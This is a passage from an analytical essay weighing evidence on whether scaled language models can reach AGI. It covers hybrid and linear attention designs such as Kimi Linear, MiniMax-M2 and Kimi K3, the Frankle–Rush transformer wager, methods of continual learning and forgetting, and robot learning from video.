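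In most layers, hybrids replace full attention with linear attention or another method that needs less compute. They keep full attention in the remaining layers so that the model can still look up an exact name or number. Lai and colleagues give Alibaba's Qwen line as an example. The substitute layers may also help with state tracking, which means keeping an up-to-date record of something that changes, such as the position of the pieces in a chess game. *Comparing Transformers and Hybrid Models at the Token Level* (Li and Merrill, 2026) notes that recurrent layers should in theory ease pure transformers' weakness at this. Ai2's *Which tokens does a hybrid model predict better?* (2026) compares the research institute's Olmo 3 transformer with its Olmo Hybrid and reports that hybrids can match or beat transformers on standard benchmarks.

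In a common version of text diffusion, the training software blanks out a random share of the tokens in a passage, and the network learns to fill them in from the context on both sides. To generate text, the model starts with a row of blanks and fills in many of them at each pass, whereas an ordinary language model adds one token at a time from left to right. The network is usually a transformer, so diffusion changes the training goal but leaves the architecture mostly the same.

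Some researchers want models to reason in internal states instead of words. A reasoning model ordinarily writes out each step and reads it back, so every intermediate result has to be put into tokens, which hold little information. M2 has a vocabulary of 200,064 tokens, so each token can carry at most about 18 bits, while the internal state behind it consists of 3,072 numbers. A model can avoid this limit by feeding the state straight back into its input or by running it through the same layers several times, but then nobody can read the intermediate steps.

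### Kimi Linear and MiniMax-M2

Two Chinese companies tested whether cheaper attention makes a model less capable, and in 2025 they came to opposite decisions.

In *Kimi Linear*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues at Moonshot (2025) trained a hybrid with 48 billion weights, 3 billion of them active for each token. For comparison, they trained a full-attention model by an identical recipe. The hybrid did better on every task they evaluated, with short texts, long texts and reinforcement learning. On MMLU-Pro, a harder successor to the MMLU test, it scored 51.0 and the full-attention model 47.2. The hybrid also needed up to 75% less cache, because about three quarters of its layers have no growing cache, and it generated text up to six times as fast at a length of a million tokens.

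MiniMax went the other way, from a hybrid of linear and full attention in MiniMax-Text-01 to full attention in all 62 layers of M2. Haohai Sun, who led M2's pretraining, explains in *Why Did M2 End Up as a Full Attention Model?* that the older hybrid had matched full attention on the benchmarks of the time. At a larger scale, it was clearly worse at multi-hop reasoning, which requires combining several facts in sequence. The team devised a proxy metric for this weakness and improved the hybrid until it seemed to catch up, but couldn't tell whether the metric would still predict real performance in a bigger model. Finding out would have taken a great deal of computation, which efficient attention was meant to save.

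The software was also immature. Linear attention was more sensitive to rounding errors and lacked good support for prefix caching, in which a server reuses its work from an earlier request when a new one begins with the same text.

MiniMax also tried hybrids with sliding-window attention, where a token can attend only to the most recent stretch of text. The team continued M2's pretraining with various mixtures of full and sliding-window attention, for hundreds of billions to trillions of tokens. The table gives some of the scores from *The MiniMax-M2 Series*. The last three rows show scores after fine-tuning.

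| Test | Full attention | Sliding-window hybrid |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 85.5 | 85.6 |
| Finding common words in 32,000 tokens (RULER) | 99.0 | 99.0 |
| Finding common words in 128,000 tokens (RULER) | 90.0 | 72.0 |
| Translation into a rare language from materials in the prompt (MTOB) | 44.8 | 27.2 |
| Repairing real software (SWE-bench Verified) | 54.7 | 50.2 |
| Customer service, retail (τ²-Bench) | 62.3 | 67.5 |
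| Customer service, telecom (τ²-Bench) | 32.5 | 21.0 |

The hybrid performed slightly worse on short texts and much worse on long ones. A team that had looked only at the first two rows would have thought the saving did not hurt performance.

These results are compatible with Moonshot's. Moonshot trained its hybrid from the start with an improved linear layer, while MiniMax converted a model that had begun with full attention, using a different substitute. Sun suspects that the conversion was part of the problem, because a network's patterns for looking up distant text form early in pretraining and later training can hardly change them. However, Kimi Linear was a small model, and MiniMax's old hybrid had also looked fine at small scale.

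Sun doubts that anyone with unlimited computing power would bother with linear or sparse attention, and describes the search for alternatives as "a race to save compute". Whether a substitute works affects how much labs pay to process long texts, but the model learns from the same material either way.

### What the models of 2026 use

Moonshot soon tested the design at a larger scale with Kimi K3, whose weights it released in late July 2026. Raschka's *Kimi K3 Architecture Notes* describes the model as essentially a scaled-up Kimi Linear. K3 has 2.8 trillion weights, 58 times as many as Kimi Linear, and uses linear attention in 69 of its 93 layers and full attention in the other 24. The full-attention share is close to the median of about a quarter that *The Capability Convergence Hypothesis* (2026) finds among seven hybrids from 2026.

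Moonshot reported that K3's scaling efficiency was about 2.5 times that of its previous model, K2 (Kimi, 2026). This figure combines the effects of changes in architecture, training methods and data, so it is unknown how much of the gain came from the new attention mechanism. The company acknowledged that K3 still trailed the best closed models of the time, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol.

K3 also weakened one of MiniMax's objections. The developers of vLLM, open-source software for running language models, had to redesign its prefix caching to serve K3. vLLM's *Kimi K3 Is Here* (2026) notes that every hybrid with linear layers now benefits from the redesign.

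In November 2026 Moonshot went further with K3.1 Pro. According to Raschka, it kept the 69 linear layers and replaced the other 24 with sparse attention, which selects up to 2,048 earlier tokens for each query, so no layer in the model's text network still runs full attention. MiniMax has also changed course again, and its M3 model uses the sparse attention that Lai and colleagues developed. Raschka observes in *MiniMax M2 Technical Report Notes* that many other recent models mix full attention with sliding-window or linear layers. Meta's Muse Glimmer combines local and global attention, and GLM-5.3-Flash combines Moonshot's linear layers with other kinds.

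OpenAI, Anthropic and Google publish no layer-by-layer description of their leading models, so outsiders can't tell how much full attention is left in GPT, Claude or Gemini. OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss models of 2025 use sliding windows in some layers, so the company knows the method, but its flagship may not use it. One of these labs could have replaced most of its attention layers a year ago without anyone outside noticing. If so, the change didn't affect the public argument about language models, because people were judging the models by what they could do.

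### The Frankle–Rush wager

In 2022 the machine-learning researcher Jonathan Frankle bet Sasha Rush, another researcher in the field, that a "Transformer-like" model would still have the best results on most language-processing benchmarks on 1 January 2027. Manifold's prediction market on the bet, *Is attention all you need?*, reproduces the exact terms.

Rush had been impressed by S4, an early state-space model, and wanted to believe that a small academic lab could still come up with something radically new, but by October 2022 Rush expected to lose the bet. Rush told Chris Potts (2022), in *Podcast episode*, that labs training very large models have to plan years ahead, so they might not risk a major change even if a better architecture existed. Rush said the bet was as much about "the sociology of science" as about language processing. According to TubeGraph's summary of a podcast, Frankle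 thinks science advances in big leaps with periods of consolidation between them, so it is "ahistorical" to expect something to replace the transformer suddenly.

With less than four weeks left, Frankle will probably win, though forecasts have differed widely. Manifold's traders gave his side 64% in April 2026, while 19 forecasters had given 98% in late 2025 on a nearly identical Metaculus question, *Will transformer models be the state-of-the-art on most natural language processing benchmarks* (2024). Small numbers of participants may explain part of the gap, and the word "Transformer-like" probably explains some of it too.

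A Manifold trader reported asking Rush about mixture of experts and being told that it counts as a transformer as long as the experts are transformers. Hybrids are harder to classify. Manifold's *Will the first AGI be a transformer model?* counts linear attention as a form of attention, which would make K3 a transformer throughout, but vLLM's developers describe K3 as a departure from the standard design. Manifold's *Significant advancement in frontier AI model architecture by 2027?* would accept a text diffusion model as a new architecture. In 2022, Rush was unsure whether diffusion should count and wanted to discuss it with Frankle. Even an agreed definition would be hard to apply to models whose designs are secret.

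Neither outcome would be strong evidence for one thesis over the other. If a win for Frankle had a probability of 0.95 under the narrow thesis and 0.93 under the broad-only hypothesis, it would favour the narrow thesis by less than a tenth of a deciban. A win for Rush would favour broad-only by about 1.5 decibans (0.07 against 0.05), and even that is probably an overestimate, because Rush was always most likely to win through a state-space or hybrid network trained on the same text as other models. The kind of system LeCun is building, which learns mainly by predicting summaries of video, would hardly compete on language benchmarks, so LeCun could have taken Frankle's side without contradicting himself.

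### Shazeer's move to OpenAI

The Information (2026) reported on 17 June 2026 that Noam Shazeer, a main author of the 2017 transformer paper who helped lead Google's Gemini models, was leaving Google for OpenAI. Shopifreaks' *OpenAI hires Google DeepMind researcher Noam Shazeer away from Google* (2026), which relays that story, says he is to work on new model architectures and on evolving the transformer itself. Huxiu's *AI传奇诺姆·沙泽尔离开谷歌加入OpenAI* (2026) reports that OpenAI's Mark Chen welcomed him as head of architecture research.

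The hire is good evidence that OpenAI thinks better architectures are worth a lot of money, but it would think so under any of the three hypotheses. If scaling language models leads to AGI, a saving like the 2.5 times that Moonshot reported gets OpenAI there sooner or more cheaply, and OpenAI's computing bills are so large that the saving would repay almost any salary. If scaling falls short, OpenAI needs a replacement, and Shazeer, whose job covers both possibilities, is an obvious person to look for one.

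The move may also have had little to do with architecture. Huxiu attributes it largely to frustration with Google's slow internal approvals. The data Shazeer's group trains its networks on would be more informative than the appointment. A new type of layer that learns from the usual large amounts of text would fit the narrow thesis. But if OpenAI spent most of its pretraining budget on something other than human-produced material, that would be surprising if the thesis were true.

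### Three levels of change

Replacing the transformer need not count against the narrow thesis, because its successor could also learn by predicting text. Dubach's *The Last Architecture Designed by Hand* quotes Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, as betting that there is another architecture to find, as big a gain "as transformers were over LSTMs". LSTMs, or long short-term memory networks, are recurrent networks that researchers used for language before 2017, and they too learned to predict the next word of human text. The transformer learned more from the same kind of data with the same goal, and nobody concluded that predicting text had been a dead end. According to TubeGraph's summary, Frankle thinks it unclear whether transformers are fundamentally better or whether LSTMs could have gone as far with the same collective effort.

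Altman's precedent is therefore a change of architecture within the recipe. To judge whether the next change of architecture counts against the narrow thesis, we need to know what else changes with it.

| What changes | Examples | What stays the same | Evidence against the narrow thesis |
|---|---|---|---|
| The computation | Mixture of experts, sparse and linear attention, hybrids | Human-produced data and the training goal | Almost none |
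| The training goal | Text diffusion | Human-produced data | Weak |
| The data and the goal | Prediction of abstract summaries of video, learning mainly from the system's own experience | Large networks and gradient descent | Strong, if the system succeeds without a language model inside it |

More efficient computation, if anything, helps the narrow thesis. Scaling has to reach AGI with computing power that people can assemble, and a more efficient layer lets them run a larger model or a longer context with the same amount.

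A new training goal would matter slightly more. If text diffusion overtook ordinary language models, anyone who thought that predicting the next token was the key to intelligence would have to reconsider. But the diffusion model would still get most of its competence from human-produced text, so it would pass the competence rule. Sceptics could also raise the same objections to it. Byrnes's complaint that language models draw their power from imitating what people wrote, for example, applies equally to a model that fills in blanks. Reasoning in internal states is harder to classify, because developers can add it to a pretrained language model and keep rewarding correct final answers. In that form it belongs with the changes to computation.

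A change in both training data and training goal bears directly on the disagreement between the two theses. Suppose a network that learned from video, or from its own actions after release, matched the best language models with no pretraining on human text. Using the figures from the earlier worked example, this would favour broad-only over the narrow thesis by a ratio of 6, or nearly 8 decibans. The ratio would be smaller if rival routes were likely to work anyway.

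Some systems don't fit neatly into one row. A network that predicts the next frame of raw sensor recordings has nearly the same training goal as a language model and differs only in its data. It belongs with the last group, because the narrow thesis depends on most of the system's competence coming from human-produced material.

### Would a new architecture show that the old recipe had run out?

One could object that labs don't abandon a design that is still working. Rush explained in 2022 that the pressure to keep the transformer is strong because chip makers build it into their hardware, which makes alternatives even harder to explore. If a lab switched anyway, that might mean that scaling the transformer was no longer worthwhile. Dubach adds that several papers have proved that the transformer's worst properties are structural, so better data or more computation can't remove them. The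 main example is the amount of computation attention requires, which grows with the square of the input length.

Moonshot's experience shows that a lab can switch designs before the old one has reached its limits. It replaced three quarters of the full-attention layers because the substitute was more efficient and, in its own comparison, better. The proofs about how much computation exact attention needs over long texts also give the objector less support than they seem to, because they don't limit what a network can learn from those texts. The weakness at state tracking is a better example for the objector, since it concerns what a model can do. But developers can address it by adding recurrent layers to a model that trains on the same data, as Ai2 did.

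Developers can test whether an old design has reached a limit or is just less efficient than a new one by training both at several sizes and plotting loss against computation. If the old design always needs 2.5 times as much computation to reach the same loss, it can still match the new one and has not reached a limit. If its curve flattens while the new one keeps falling, it has. Even then, the new network would be improving by predicting the same human-produced text, which is what the narrow thesis says should work. The results would count against the narrow thesis if every known design flattened on that text while a system with a different source of data kept improving. The flattening alone would count against it, even before anyone had a replacement.

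The objection succeeds against the strict reading of the narrow thesis, on which AGI has to come from the same kind of transformer. Someone who had insisted on full attention in every layer would have to count K3.1 Pro as a step away from the thesis. The objection could also succeed on practical grounds. If a new layer made training a thousand times cheaper, the new design might reach AGI on a budget people could raise when the old one could not. A supporter could still fairly claim that predicting human text had been enough, but not that the transformers of 2026 only needed to be bigger.

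## Would models that keep learning after release settle the matter?

That would depend on how the models learned. A language model that gets better at a job by keeping good notes would support the narrow thesis, while a network that learns the same job from its own experience, without ever having studied human text, would support the broad-only hypothesis. Researchers are trying both, along with several methods in between.

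Continual learning means that a model makes lasting improvements from experience after release without losing earlier skills. Most companies still put what they learn from users into the next version of a model and leave the current one unchanged, according to the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break*.

### Why neural networks forget

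A network that trains on new material often loses earlier skills, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. This happens because gradient descent changes weights to reduce the error on the current examples, even if an older skill depends on those weights.

A network with two weights is enough to show the problem. Suppose its output is w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ and both weights start at zero. Task A is to output 2 when the inputs are (1, 1). Gradient descent raises both weights equally until they reach (1, 1), which gives the correct output. Task B is to output 0 when the inputs are (1, 0). Only w₁ affects that output, so training lowers w₁ to 0 and leaves w₂ at 1. The network now solves task B, but its output on task A has dropped from 2 to 1. Weights of (0, 2) would have solved both tasks, and gradient descent on both together would have reached them.

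The same is true of real networks. As *Metalearning Continual Learning Algorithms* explains, networks that forget one task when they then learn another can typically do both well when trained on both together, so a lack of capacity is not usually the cause. A common remedy is replay, which mixes examples of the old tasks into the new training.

To measure forgetting, researchers test the model on every task after every stage of training. *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (2026), a comparison of methods by researchers at UC Berkeley and elsewhere, writes R(i, j) for the score on task j after stage i, with stage 0 as the original model. For K tasks:

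backward transfer = average of R(K, k) − R(k, k), for k from 1 to K − 1

forward transfer = average of R(k − 1, k) − R(0, k), for k from 2 to K

Suppose a model scores 70 on accounting just after studying it, and its accounting score falls to 45 after it goes on to study biology. Its backward transfer is −25. Its forward transfer is positive if studying accounting raised its biology score before it saw any biology.

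A network can also lose its ability to learn. In 2024 Shibhansh Dohare, Sutton and colleagues reported in *Nature* that standard networks, given a long series of tasks, gradually got worse at learning new ones, until they did no better than a shallow network. Their remedy, continual backpropagation, preserved this ability by repeatedly resetting a few little-used units to random values. Remembering old tasks is a separate problem, so Sutton's later remark that the ideas behind the algorithm can also cure forgetting goes further than the 2024 result.

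Much of the work since then has been on language models. The survey *Continual Learning in Transition* (2026) covers methods for every stage from continued pretraining to learning after release. For telling the two theses apart, the most important difference among these methods is where the system keeps what it has learned.

### Learning without changing the weights

A language model can already learn within its context window. If you give it a company's style guide, it will follow the guide for the rest of that conversation but won't remember it in the next one. *Nested Learning* (Behrouz et al., 2025) compares this to anterograde amnesia, a condition in which people keep their old memories but can't form new ones.

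Written notes can carry a lesson from one conversation to the next. The essay *Prosaic Continual Learning* describes a simple version, which existing products partly use. After each task, the model writes a few short memories that stay in every later context window, and longer documentation that it can look up. Suppose the window holds a million tokens and a task needs half of them. If the model does ten tasks a day and adds 1,000 tokens of memories after each, the memories fill the other half in 50 days. By then the developer may have released a new model, which can be given the memories and compress them.

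The essay's author suspects that memory has worked poorly so far because writing good notes is hard. The model has to work out what a fresh copy of itself would not know and how that copy would interpret the note. Developers could train this skill with reinforcement learning. One copy would do a task and write notes, and other copies would attempt similar and unrelated tasks with those notes. The reward would combine all the scores, minus a penalty for length. Including unrelated tasks would teach the model when to ignore a note. The author had not tried this.

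In *Learning on the Job*, Tablan, Taylor and Bernhem (2026) tested external memory with Mistral Large and Claude Sonnet 5 without changing the models' weights. After each episode, their software turned feedback, either a correction or a verdict of success or failure, into plain-language rules that the model could retrieve later. The models performed equally well with and without memory at first, but those with memory improved as the rules accumulated, while those without it stayed flat. All three researchers work for The Memory Company, which sells such software, so they had an interest in the result.

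### Changing the weights

Developers can also add new knowledge to a model's weights by periodically training a new version. *Revisiting Replay and Gradient Alignment for Continual Pre-Training of Large Language Models* trained Llama-type models on one language after another, with 100 billion tokens for each. Replay and gradient alignment, which favours updates that help with both old and new material, each made learning more stable and prevented forgetting.

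If new versions of a model come often enough, frequent releases become hard to distinguish from continual learning. Cursor's five-hour cycle for its model Composer is a step in that direction. *Prosaic Continual Learning* describes a system that would look to its users like a single model that kept learning. It would store the last hour's lessons in a buffer, train them into a copy of the model and then swap the copy in.

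Other methods make small updates during use. A model gains nothing on average from training on an unfiltered sample of its own output, because the sample already follows the model's own probability distribution, so the average gradient is zero. Useful updates need added information, such as a new document, a reward or a correction.

*Self-Adapting Language Models* (2025), from MIT, describes SEAL, a method in which a model reads a new passage and writes its own training material about it, called a self-edit. SEAL fine-tunes the model on the self-edit, tests it, and uses reinforcement learning to favour self-edits that lead to better results. Most of the experiments tested one edit at a time. When the researchers gave the model a stream of passages, its performance on the earlier ones gradually declined. They had not trained it to retain old material, so this was a baseline rather than the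 best the method could do. SEAL also needs much more computation than other reinforcement learning for language models. A follow-up, *STABLE* (2025), adds a gate that measures how much each edit makes the model forget, and rejects or scales down edits that cause too much forgetting.

*CLaaS* (Fallah, Naihin and colleagues, 2026) presents a service that updates a model's weights while people use it through an ordinary chat interface. Real situations happen only once, so the software stores each attempt and trains on it repeatedly. On one adversarial task, the weight updates helped more with later situations and caused less forgetting than in-context learning did. This is a counterexample to the idea that notes are always safer than weight updates, though one task can't show how common such cases are.

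### Titans and Hope

Google's Titans and Hope build updating into the network. The Decoder's *Google outlines MIRAS and Titans, a possible path toward continuously learning AI* describes the aim as a model that keeps learning during use.

Part of a Titans layer is a memory that learns while the model reads. In its simplest form, the memory is a matrix M that should return the value v when it receives the key k. For each token, the layer takes one step of gradient descent on the squared error:

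M_new = M_old − η (M_old k − v) kᵀ

If the memory already returns v, the bracket is zero and nothing changes. A larger error causes a larger change, which is why Google Research's *Introducing Nested Learning* describes Titans as prioritising surprising material. If k has length 1 and η is 1, the new matrix returns exactly v. Basic linear attention instead adds every key and value to a running total, even when the memory already returns v.

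Hope, which Behrouz and colleagues introduced in 2025, also lets the memory generate its own keys, values and step sizes, so the network learns how to update itself. It then adds a chain of feed-forward blocks. In an ordinary transformer, the contents of attention change with every token and the feed-forward weights never change after training. Hope's blocks update at various rates between those extremes, so the fast blocks can adapt quickly while the slow ones retain knowledge for longer.

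To test continual learning, Behrouz and colleagues converted pretrained Llama 3 models to use these multi-speed blocks and continued their pretraining on 15 billion tokens. The models then learned to translate two languages, Manchu and Kalamang, from material in the context. Ordinary in-context learning worked for each language separately, but performance dropped sharply when the model studied one after the other. The version of Hope with three extra levels of memory almost matched the scores from studying each language separately.

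The team also trained models from scratch, mostly on educational web pages. At 1.3 billion weights, Hope averaged 58.04 on a set of language and common-sense tests, against 56.82 for Titans and 53.38 for an improved transformer. But Hope was much worse than a transformer at exact recall. When models trained from scratch had to find the right line among several similar ones in 16,000 tokens, the transformer scored 61.4 and Hope 14.8. *VisionHOPE* (2026) later tried using the self-modifying part in image models, ran into instability, and had to control the size of the updates.

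Behrouz and colleagues say that catastrophic forgetting is not "solved" in general. They attribute it to limited capacity, which forces a network to forget in order to make room. A model that kept learning for decades might run out of space in this way. Earlier on, while a model still has plenty of spare capacity, it forgets because of the order in which it learns, as in the two-weight example, where there was room for both tasks.

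The source of Hope's knowledge matters more than its unusual design for telling the two theses apart. Hope either learned from web text or started as a pretrained Llama, so it is a language model under the competence rule.

### Eight methods on the same model

The Berkeley comparison is probably the most informative result of 2026 on this question, because it tested eight methods on the same model and the same sequences of tasks. The model was Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model from Alibaba, with its reasoning mode switched off.

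In one experiment, the model learned three unrelated tasks in turn, with 500 training examples for each: using software tools, answering finance questions and answering biology questions. GEPA, a method that repeatedly rewrites the model's instructions, improved finance accuracy by almost 40%, but nearly all of the gain disappeared during the biology stage. SDFT, a form of self-distillation, trains the model on new material while pulling it towards its own earlier predictions. It was the only method that finished with all three scores at or above their starting levels.

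That pull became a handicap when the facts changed. The researchers tested the model on facts that had changed between monthly copies of Wikipedia, from November 2025 to February 2026, and on facts that had stayed the same. With SDFT, the score on the unchanged facts fell from about 0.30 to 0.15 (on a scale from 0 to 1). GRPO, a reinforcement learning method, learned some of the new facts without this loss. GEPA scored highest on the new facts, but its score on the unchanged ones fell from 0.32 to 0.26.

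The ranking changed again when the model had to predict from companies' annual filings whether their shares would rise. GRPO did badly because share prices are noisy and it sometimes reinforced wrong answers. SDFT's accuracy on future years rose to about 62%, but the rewritten instructions didn't generalize to those years.

In a fourth experiment, agents carried out chains of actions in a copy of Gmail, such as creating a label, renaming it and applying it to an email. Notes from earlier attempts raised a larger Qwen model's success rate on three-step chains from 32.4% to 46.5%. The 8-billion-weight model never completed a chain of three or more steps without training. After fine-tuning on a stronger agent's successful attempts, it completed 40% of three-step chains but only 6.7% of ten-step ones.

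No method was best in every setting, so success on one kind of continual learning is weak evidence of success on the others. The researchers conclude that prompts and notes alone are insufficient in most of these settings. This is some evidence against relying on notes, but an 8-billion-weight model that can't reason at length is bad at choosing what to write down. Tablan and colleagues got steady gains with much stronger models, though on an easier kind of test in which similar requests recurred.

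### The case that something is missing

Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* reports that many researchers see the lack of continual learning as a big obstacle to general-purpose AI, perhaps the biggest. The article compares language models to a brain without a hippocampus. The hippocampus stores new memories quickly in largely separate groups of neurons, so they don't overwrite old ones.

Jerry Tworek worked on OpenAI's reasoning models and is now at the startup Core Automation with Rohan Anil. In The Decoder's *Former OpenAI researcher says current AI models can't learn from mistakes*, he says that models lack a good way to update their beliefs and knowledge when they fail, whereas human learning seems to him robust and self-stabilising. He wouldn't call a model AGI unless it could work through difficulties and get itself unstuck.

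Tworek once thought that scaling reinforcement learning would lead directly to AGI. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's former top researcher says Google caught up because OpenAI stumbled*, he now thinks AGI also requires continual learning and multimodal perception, but he still expects it by about 2029. He is therefore confident in something like the broad thesis but doubts the narrow one, at least on its strict reading.

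His argument is strongest for lessons that are hard to put into words. A model can write down that a customer prefers German, but it would have more trouble recording what an experienced negotiator has learned from 200 failed deals, and the negotiator probably couldn't write it down either.

Sutton and Khurram Javed, his former student and co-founder at Oak Lab, argue from what they call the "big world hypothesis". As they explained it to Sequoia Capital, the world is vastly more complex than any agent or simulator, so whatever an agent learns in advance is only an approximation that it has to keep correcting. No amount of pretraining could include next year's prices or the unwritten rules of every office. They also call synthetic data "a big mistake", presumably because any program that generates it is much simpler than the world. They are aiming for a system with a trillion parameters that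 keeps learning on 20 watts, roughly the power a human brain uses.

The big world hypothesis is a good argument that an agent has to keep updating something, but it doesn't show that the agent has to update its weights. The agent could record new facts, such as next year's prices, in a notebook instead. The argument for updating weights needs an extra premise, for example that rereading the notes eventually takes too much compute or that some skills can't be written down.

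### The case for notes and frequent retraining

Leaders of AI companies differ on the need for continual learning. Hassabis includes it among the ideas that may still be missing. Amodei has suggested that longer context windows might be enough, as Byrnes reports in *You can't imitation-learn how to continual-learn* (2026).

*Prosaic Continual Learning* gives reasons for thinking so. People have to change their brains to learn because human working memory holds only about ten items. A language model can hold several books' worth of text in its context and look up much more within seconds. The essay distinguishes having the right information, which notes can supply, from becoming more intelligent, which would come with the next model a few months later. Adults may not become more intelligent in this sense either, since their ability to solve unfamiliar problems declines after early adulthood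 even as they accumulate knowledge and skill.

The essay also gives commercial reasons not to train separate weights for each customer. A company that trained its own copy of a model might have to repeat the training whenever a better model came out, and the provider could no longer serve many customers efficiently with the same weights. Slow adoption of weight updates is therefore only weak evidence that they don't work.

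The essay's author expected this form of learning to become quite useful during 2026 and 2027, though "quite useful" can be interpreted in many ways.

### Byrnes's argument and the replies

Byrnes thinks none of this is real continual learning, by which he means building new knowledge and not just keeping track of information. In his post, he imagines a transformer that watches another program, a deep Q network, learn the Atari game Breakout from scratch over a million iterations. Once the transformer's weights are fixed, he says, it could not keep improving as the deep Q network would have and become much better than anything it had seen, because it would have to reproduce millions of changes to another network's weights using only its own temporary activations.

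He extends this to RLVR, and so to the post-training of today's models. He argues that the only practical way to find out what a learning algorithm does over millions of steps is to run it and actually update the weights. If developers added such an algorithm to a language model, he would accept that as continual learning in principle. He doesn't expect it to work, because he thinks a closed group of language models can't invent useful concepts and get them into their own weights.

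Byrnes proposes an experiment to show why notes can't replace this. Developers would remove all linear algebra from a model's training text, then put several linear algebra textbooks in its context window. He predicts that the model would fail at difficult questions that go beyond the textbooks. During one pass through a transformer, information moves only from lower layers to higher ones. Understanding eigenvectors requires understanding matrix multiplication, which requires understanding matrices, and Byrnes thinks learning a series of new concepts that build on each other takes more successive steps than one pass allows. The model can write notes about what it has worked out, but it has to interpret them on the next pass with the same weights.

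A commenter replied that a model can get past the limit on successive steps by writing down its ideas and rereading them. It could explain a new insight so clearly that its early layers could interpret it immediately, and the stored keys and values would then work much like updated weights. Reinforcement learning could train it to write such explanations. Byrnes answered that textbooks already contain good explanations, so the model's notes would only make the textbook longer.

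The main question is whether any text could explain an unfamiliar concept to a model in a single pass. A text clearly could for a shallow concept such as a matrix, which is a table of numbers with rules for combining it with others, because the model would already know about tables and numbers. It is much less clear for a concept built on ten levels of other new concepts, where every term in the definition is also new. The commenter admitted that current models are bad at this and that special algorithms for continual learning might be necessary, but doubted that automating AI research requires learning so many levels of new concepts, because statistics, computer science and machine learning already have well-developed ones. If that is correct, language models could still build whatever comes next even if Byrnes is right about linear algebra.

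Another commenter pointed out that the same reasoning ten years ago would have ruled out models doing programming tasks that take people eight hours, which involve learning an unfamiliar codebase. Byrnes answered that someone who had read two billion lines of code could do those tasks without learning anything new. This is a fair answer, but it means ordinary benchmarks can't settle the dispute, because they contain hardly anything new to a model with so much pretraining.

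In March 2026, Byrnes offered some indirect evidence, including what he saw as agreement among mathematicians that language models had not produced useful new conceptual frameworks. A later proof by a language model would weaken this evidence much more if it introduced new concepts than if it combined known ones.

His argument also applies mainly to standard transformers. One commenter noted that a network with the right kind of recurrent state could in principle run a long learning process without changing its weights. Byrnes agreed, but thinks training could never produce such a process in practice.

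### How the route changes the verdict

The table shows what success by each route would mean, assuming that the system really could learn a demanding job.

| How the system keeps learning | Where it stores new knowledge | What success would favour |
|---|---|---|
| Context, notes and external memory | Text | Narrow thesis |
| Frequent new versions of a language model | The next version's weights | Narrow thesis |
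| Weight updates inside a language model during use | The same model's weights | Between the two, depending on how much pretraining contributes |
| A learner with no pretraining on human text | Its own weights | Broad-only hypothesis |

Success with notes would be moderate evidence for the narrow thesis. Suppose a language model with notes has a 50% chance of learning unfamiliar jobs as well as a new employee by the end of 2028 if the narrow thesis is true, and a 20% chance if the broad-only hypothesis is true. Success would then favour the narrow thesis by a ratio of 2.5, or 4 decibans. The second probability should not be close to zero, because a system might learn most office jobs and still be unable to found a new science.

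Weight updates inside a language model are harder to judge. The competence rule includes later training of the same model, so read literally, it would count any success for the narrow thesis. But the learning algorithm might be so good that it hardly needed the language model. Developers could test this by running the same algorithm from random weights with the same experience. If it learned almost nothing, pretraining was essential and the result supports the narrow thesis. If it learned most of what the pretrained model did, pretraining was only a head start, and the result is better evidence for deep learning in general. Until someone runs that comparison, success might have a probability of 0.4 under the narrow thesis and 0.3 under broad-only, which is little more than one deciban of evidence for the narrow thesis.

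If Oak Lab succeeded with a descendant of continual backpropagation, that would support broad-only, because continual backpropagation is a known deep learning method. Success with a learning rule unlike any known today would point to the new-ideas hypothesis, even if the rule ran on a neural network.

Failure would be harder to interpret than success, because its weight would depend on how AGI is defined. If language models still couldn't learn on the job in 2030, that would count heavily against the narrow thesis for anyone who thinks AGI has to be able to run a company for years without help. It would count less for someone who would accept a system that matches experts at each task and gets replaced by a better version every month.

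### What a convincing test would measure

A convincing test would give a system several weeks of work in a setting that its pretraining could not have covered, such as a company with its own software and undocumented habits, or an invented branch of mathematics. Later tasks should depend on concepts from earlier weeks, so that looking up separate facts is not enough. A second copy of the system should do the same work with the same documents but start afresh every morning. The difference in their performance would show how much the first copy had learned from experience.

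The testers would also need to measure retention. They could give the system the same broad examination in programming, languages and science before and after the job, and have it repeat some tasks from the first week at the end. Measuring only speed or only retention would be misleading. In the Berkeley experiments, GEPA learned finance quickly and then lost it, while the methods that compress context forgot little but also learned little.

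The amount of experience a system needs also matters, because one that needed 10,000 attempts to learn what a new employee picks up in 20 could rarely learn in a real workplace. Testers could count the attempts, corrections and hours that people and machines need to reach the same standard. They should report computation separately, since a machine might need few examples but a lot of computation for each.

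Testers could check whether the system can go beyond its teachers by adapting a test that Byrnes suggested when he criticised a paper in which one model learned by imitating another agent's training history. They would cut off the training data well before the teacher has mastered the task, then see whether the imitator keeps improving past that point.

At the end, the testers could delete the notes and run the system again, then restore the notes, put back the original weights, and run it once more. If the improvement disappears without the notes, the system learned through text, as we would expect under the narrow thesis. If it disappears when the original weights are back, the testers should repeat the whole job with a network that starts from random weights.

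## What do robots trained on video show?

Robots trained on video show that a neural network can learn a good deal about physical motion by watching. This slightly supports the thesis that deep learning can reach AGI. It is weaker evidence about whether scaled language models can, because language models have become good at controlling robots over the same period. The most useful evidence comes from training the same robot controller from different starting models, and researchers have run parts of that experiment.

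### Why video is harder to learn from than text

One second of low-resolution colour video, at 256 × 256 pixels and 24 frames per second, contains about 4.7 million numbers (256 × 256 × 3 × 24), while one second of speech contains about three words. People choose words to carry meaning, but most of the numbers in a video describe details that hardly matter, such as the exact position of every leaf on a tree.

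The next moment of a video is also hard to predict in a useful form. A language model can give a probability to every token in its vocabulary, but nobody can list every possible next frame. The simplest substitute is to predict the brightness of each pixel and minimize the squared error. Suppose a ball on a ridge is equally likely to roll left or right. A pixel on the left-hand path will have the value 1 if the ball goes left and 0 if it goes right, so a prediction of p has an expected squared error of

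½(1 − p)² + ½p²

which is smallest at p = ½. The network therefore learns to predict a faint ball on both sides, which never happens.

Many video generators avoid this blur with diffusion. They start from random noise and remove it step by step until one sharp version of the future is left. The repeated steps take a lot of computation. *World Action Models are Zero-shot Policies* (2026), which introduces NVIDIA's robot controller DreamZero, says they make ordinary video diffusion far too slow for a robot that has to react to what its camera sees.

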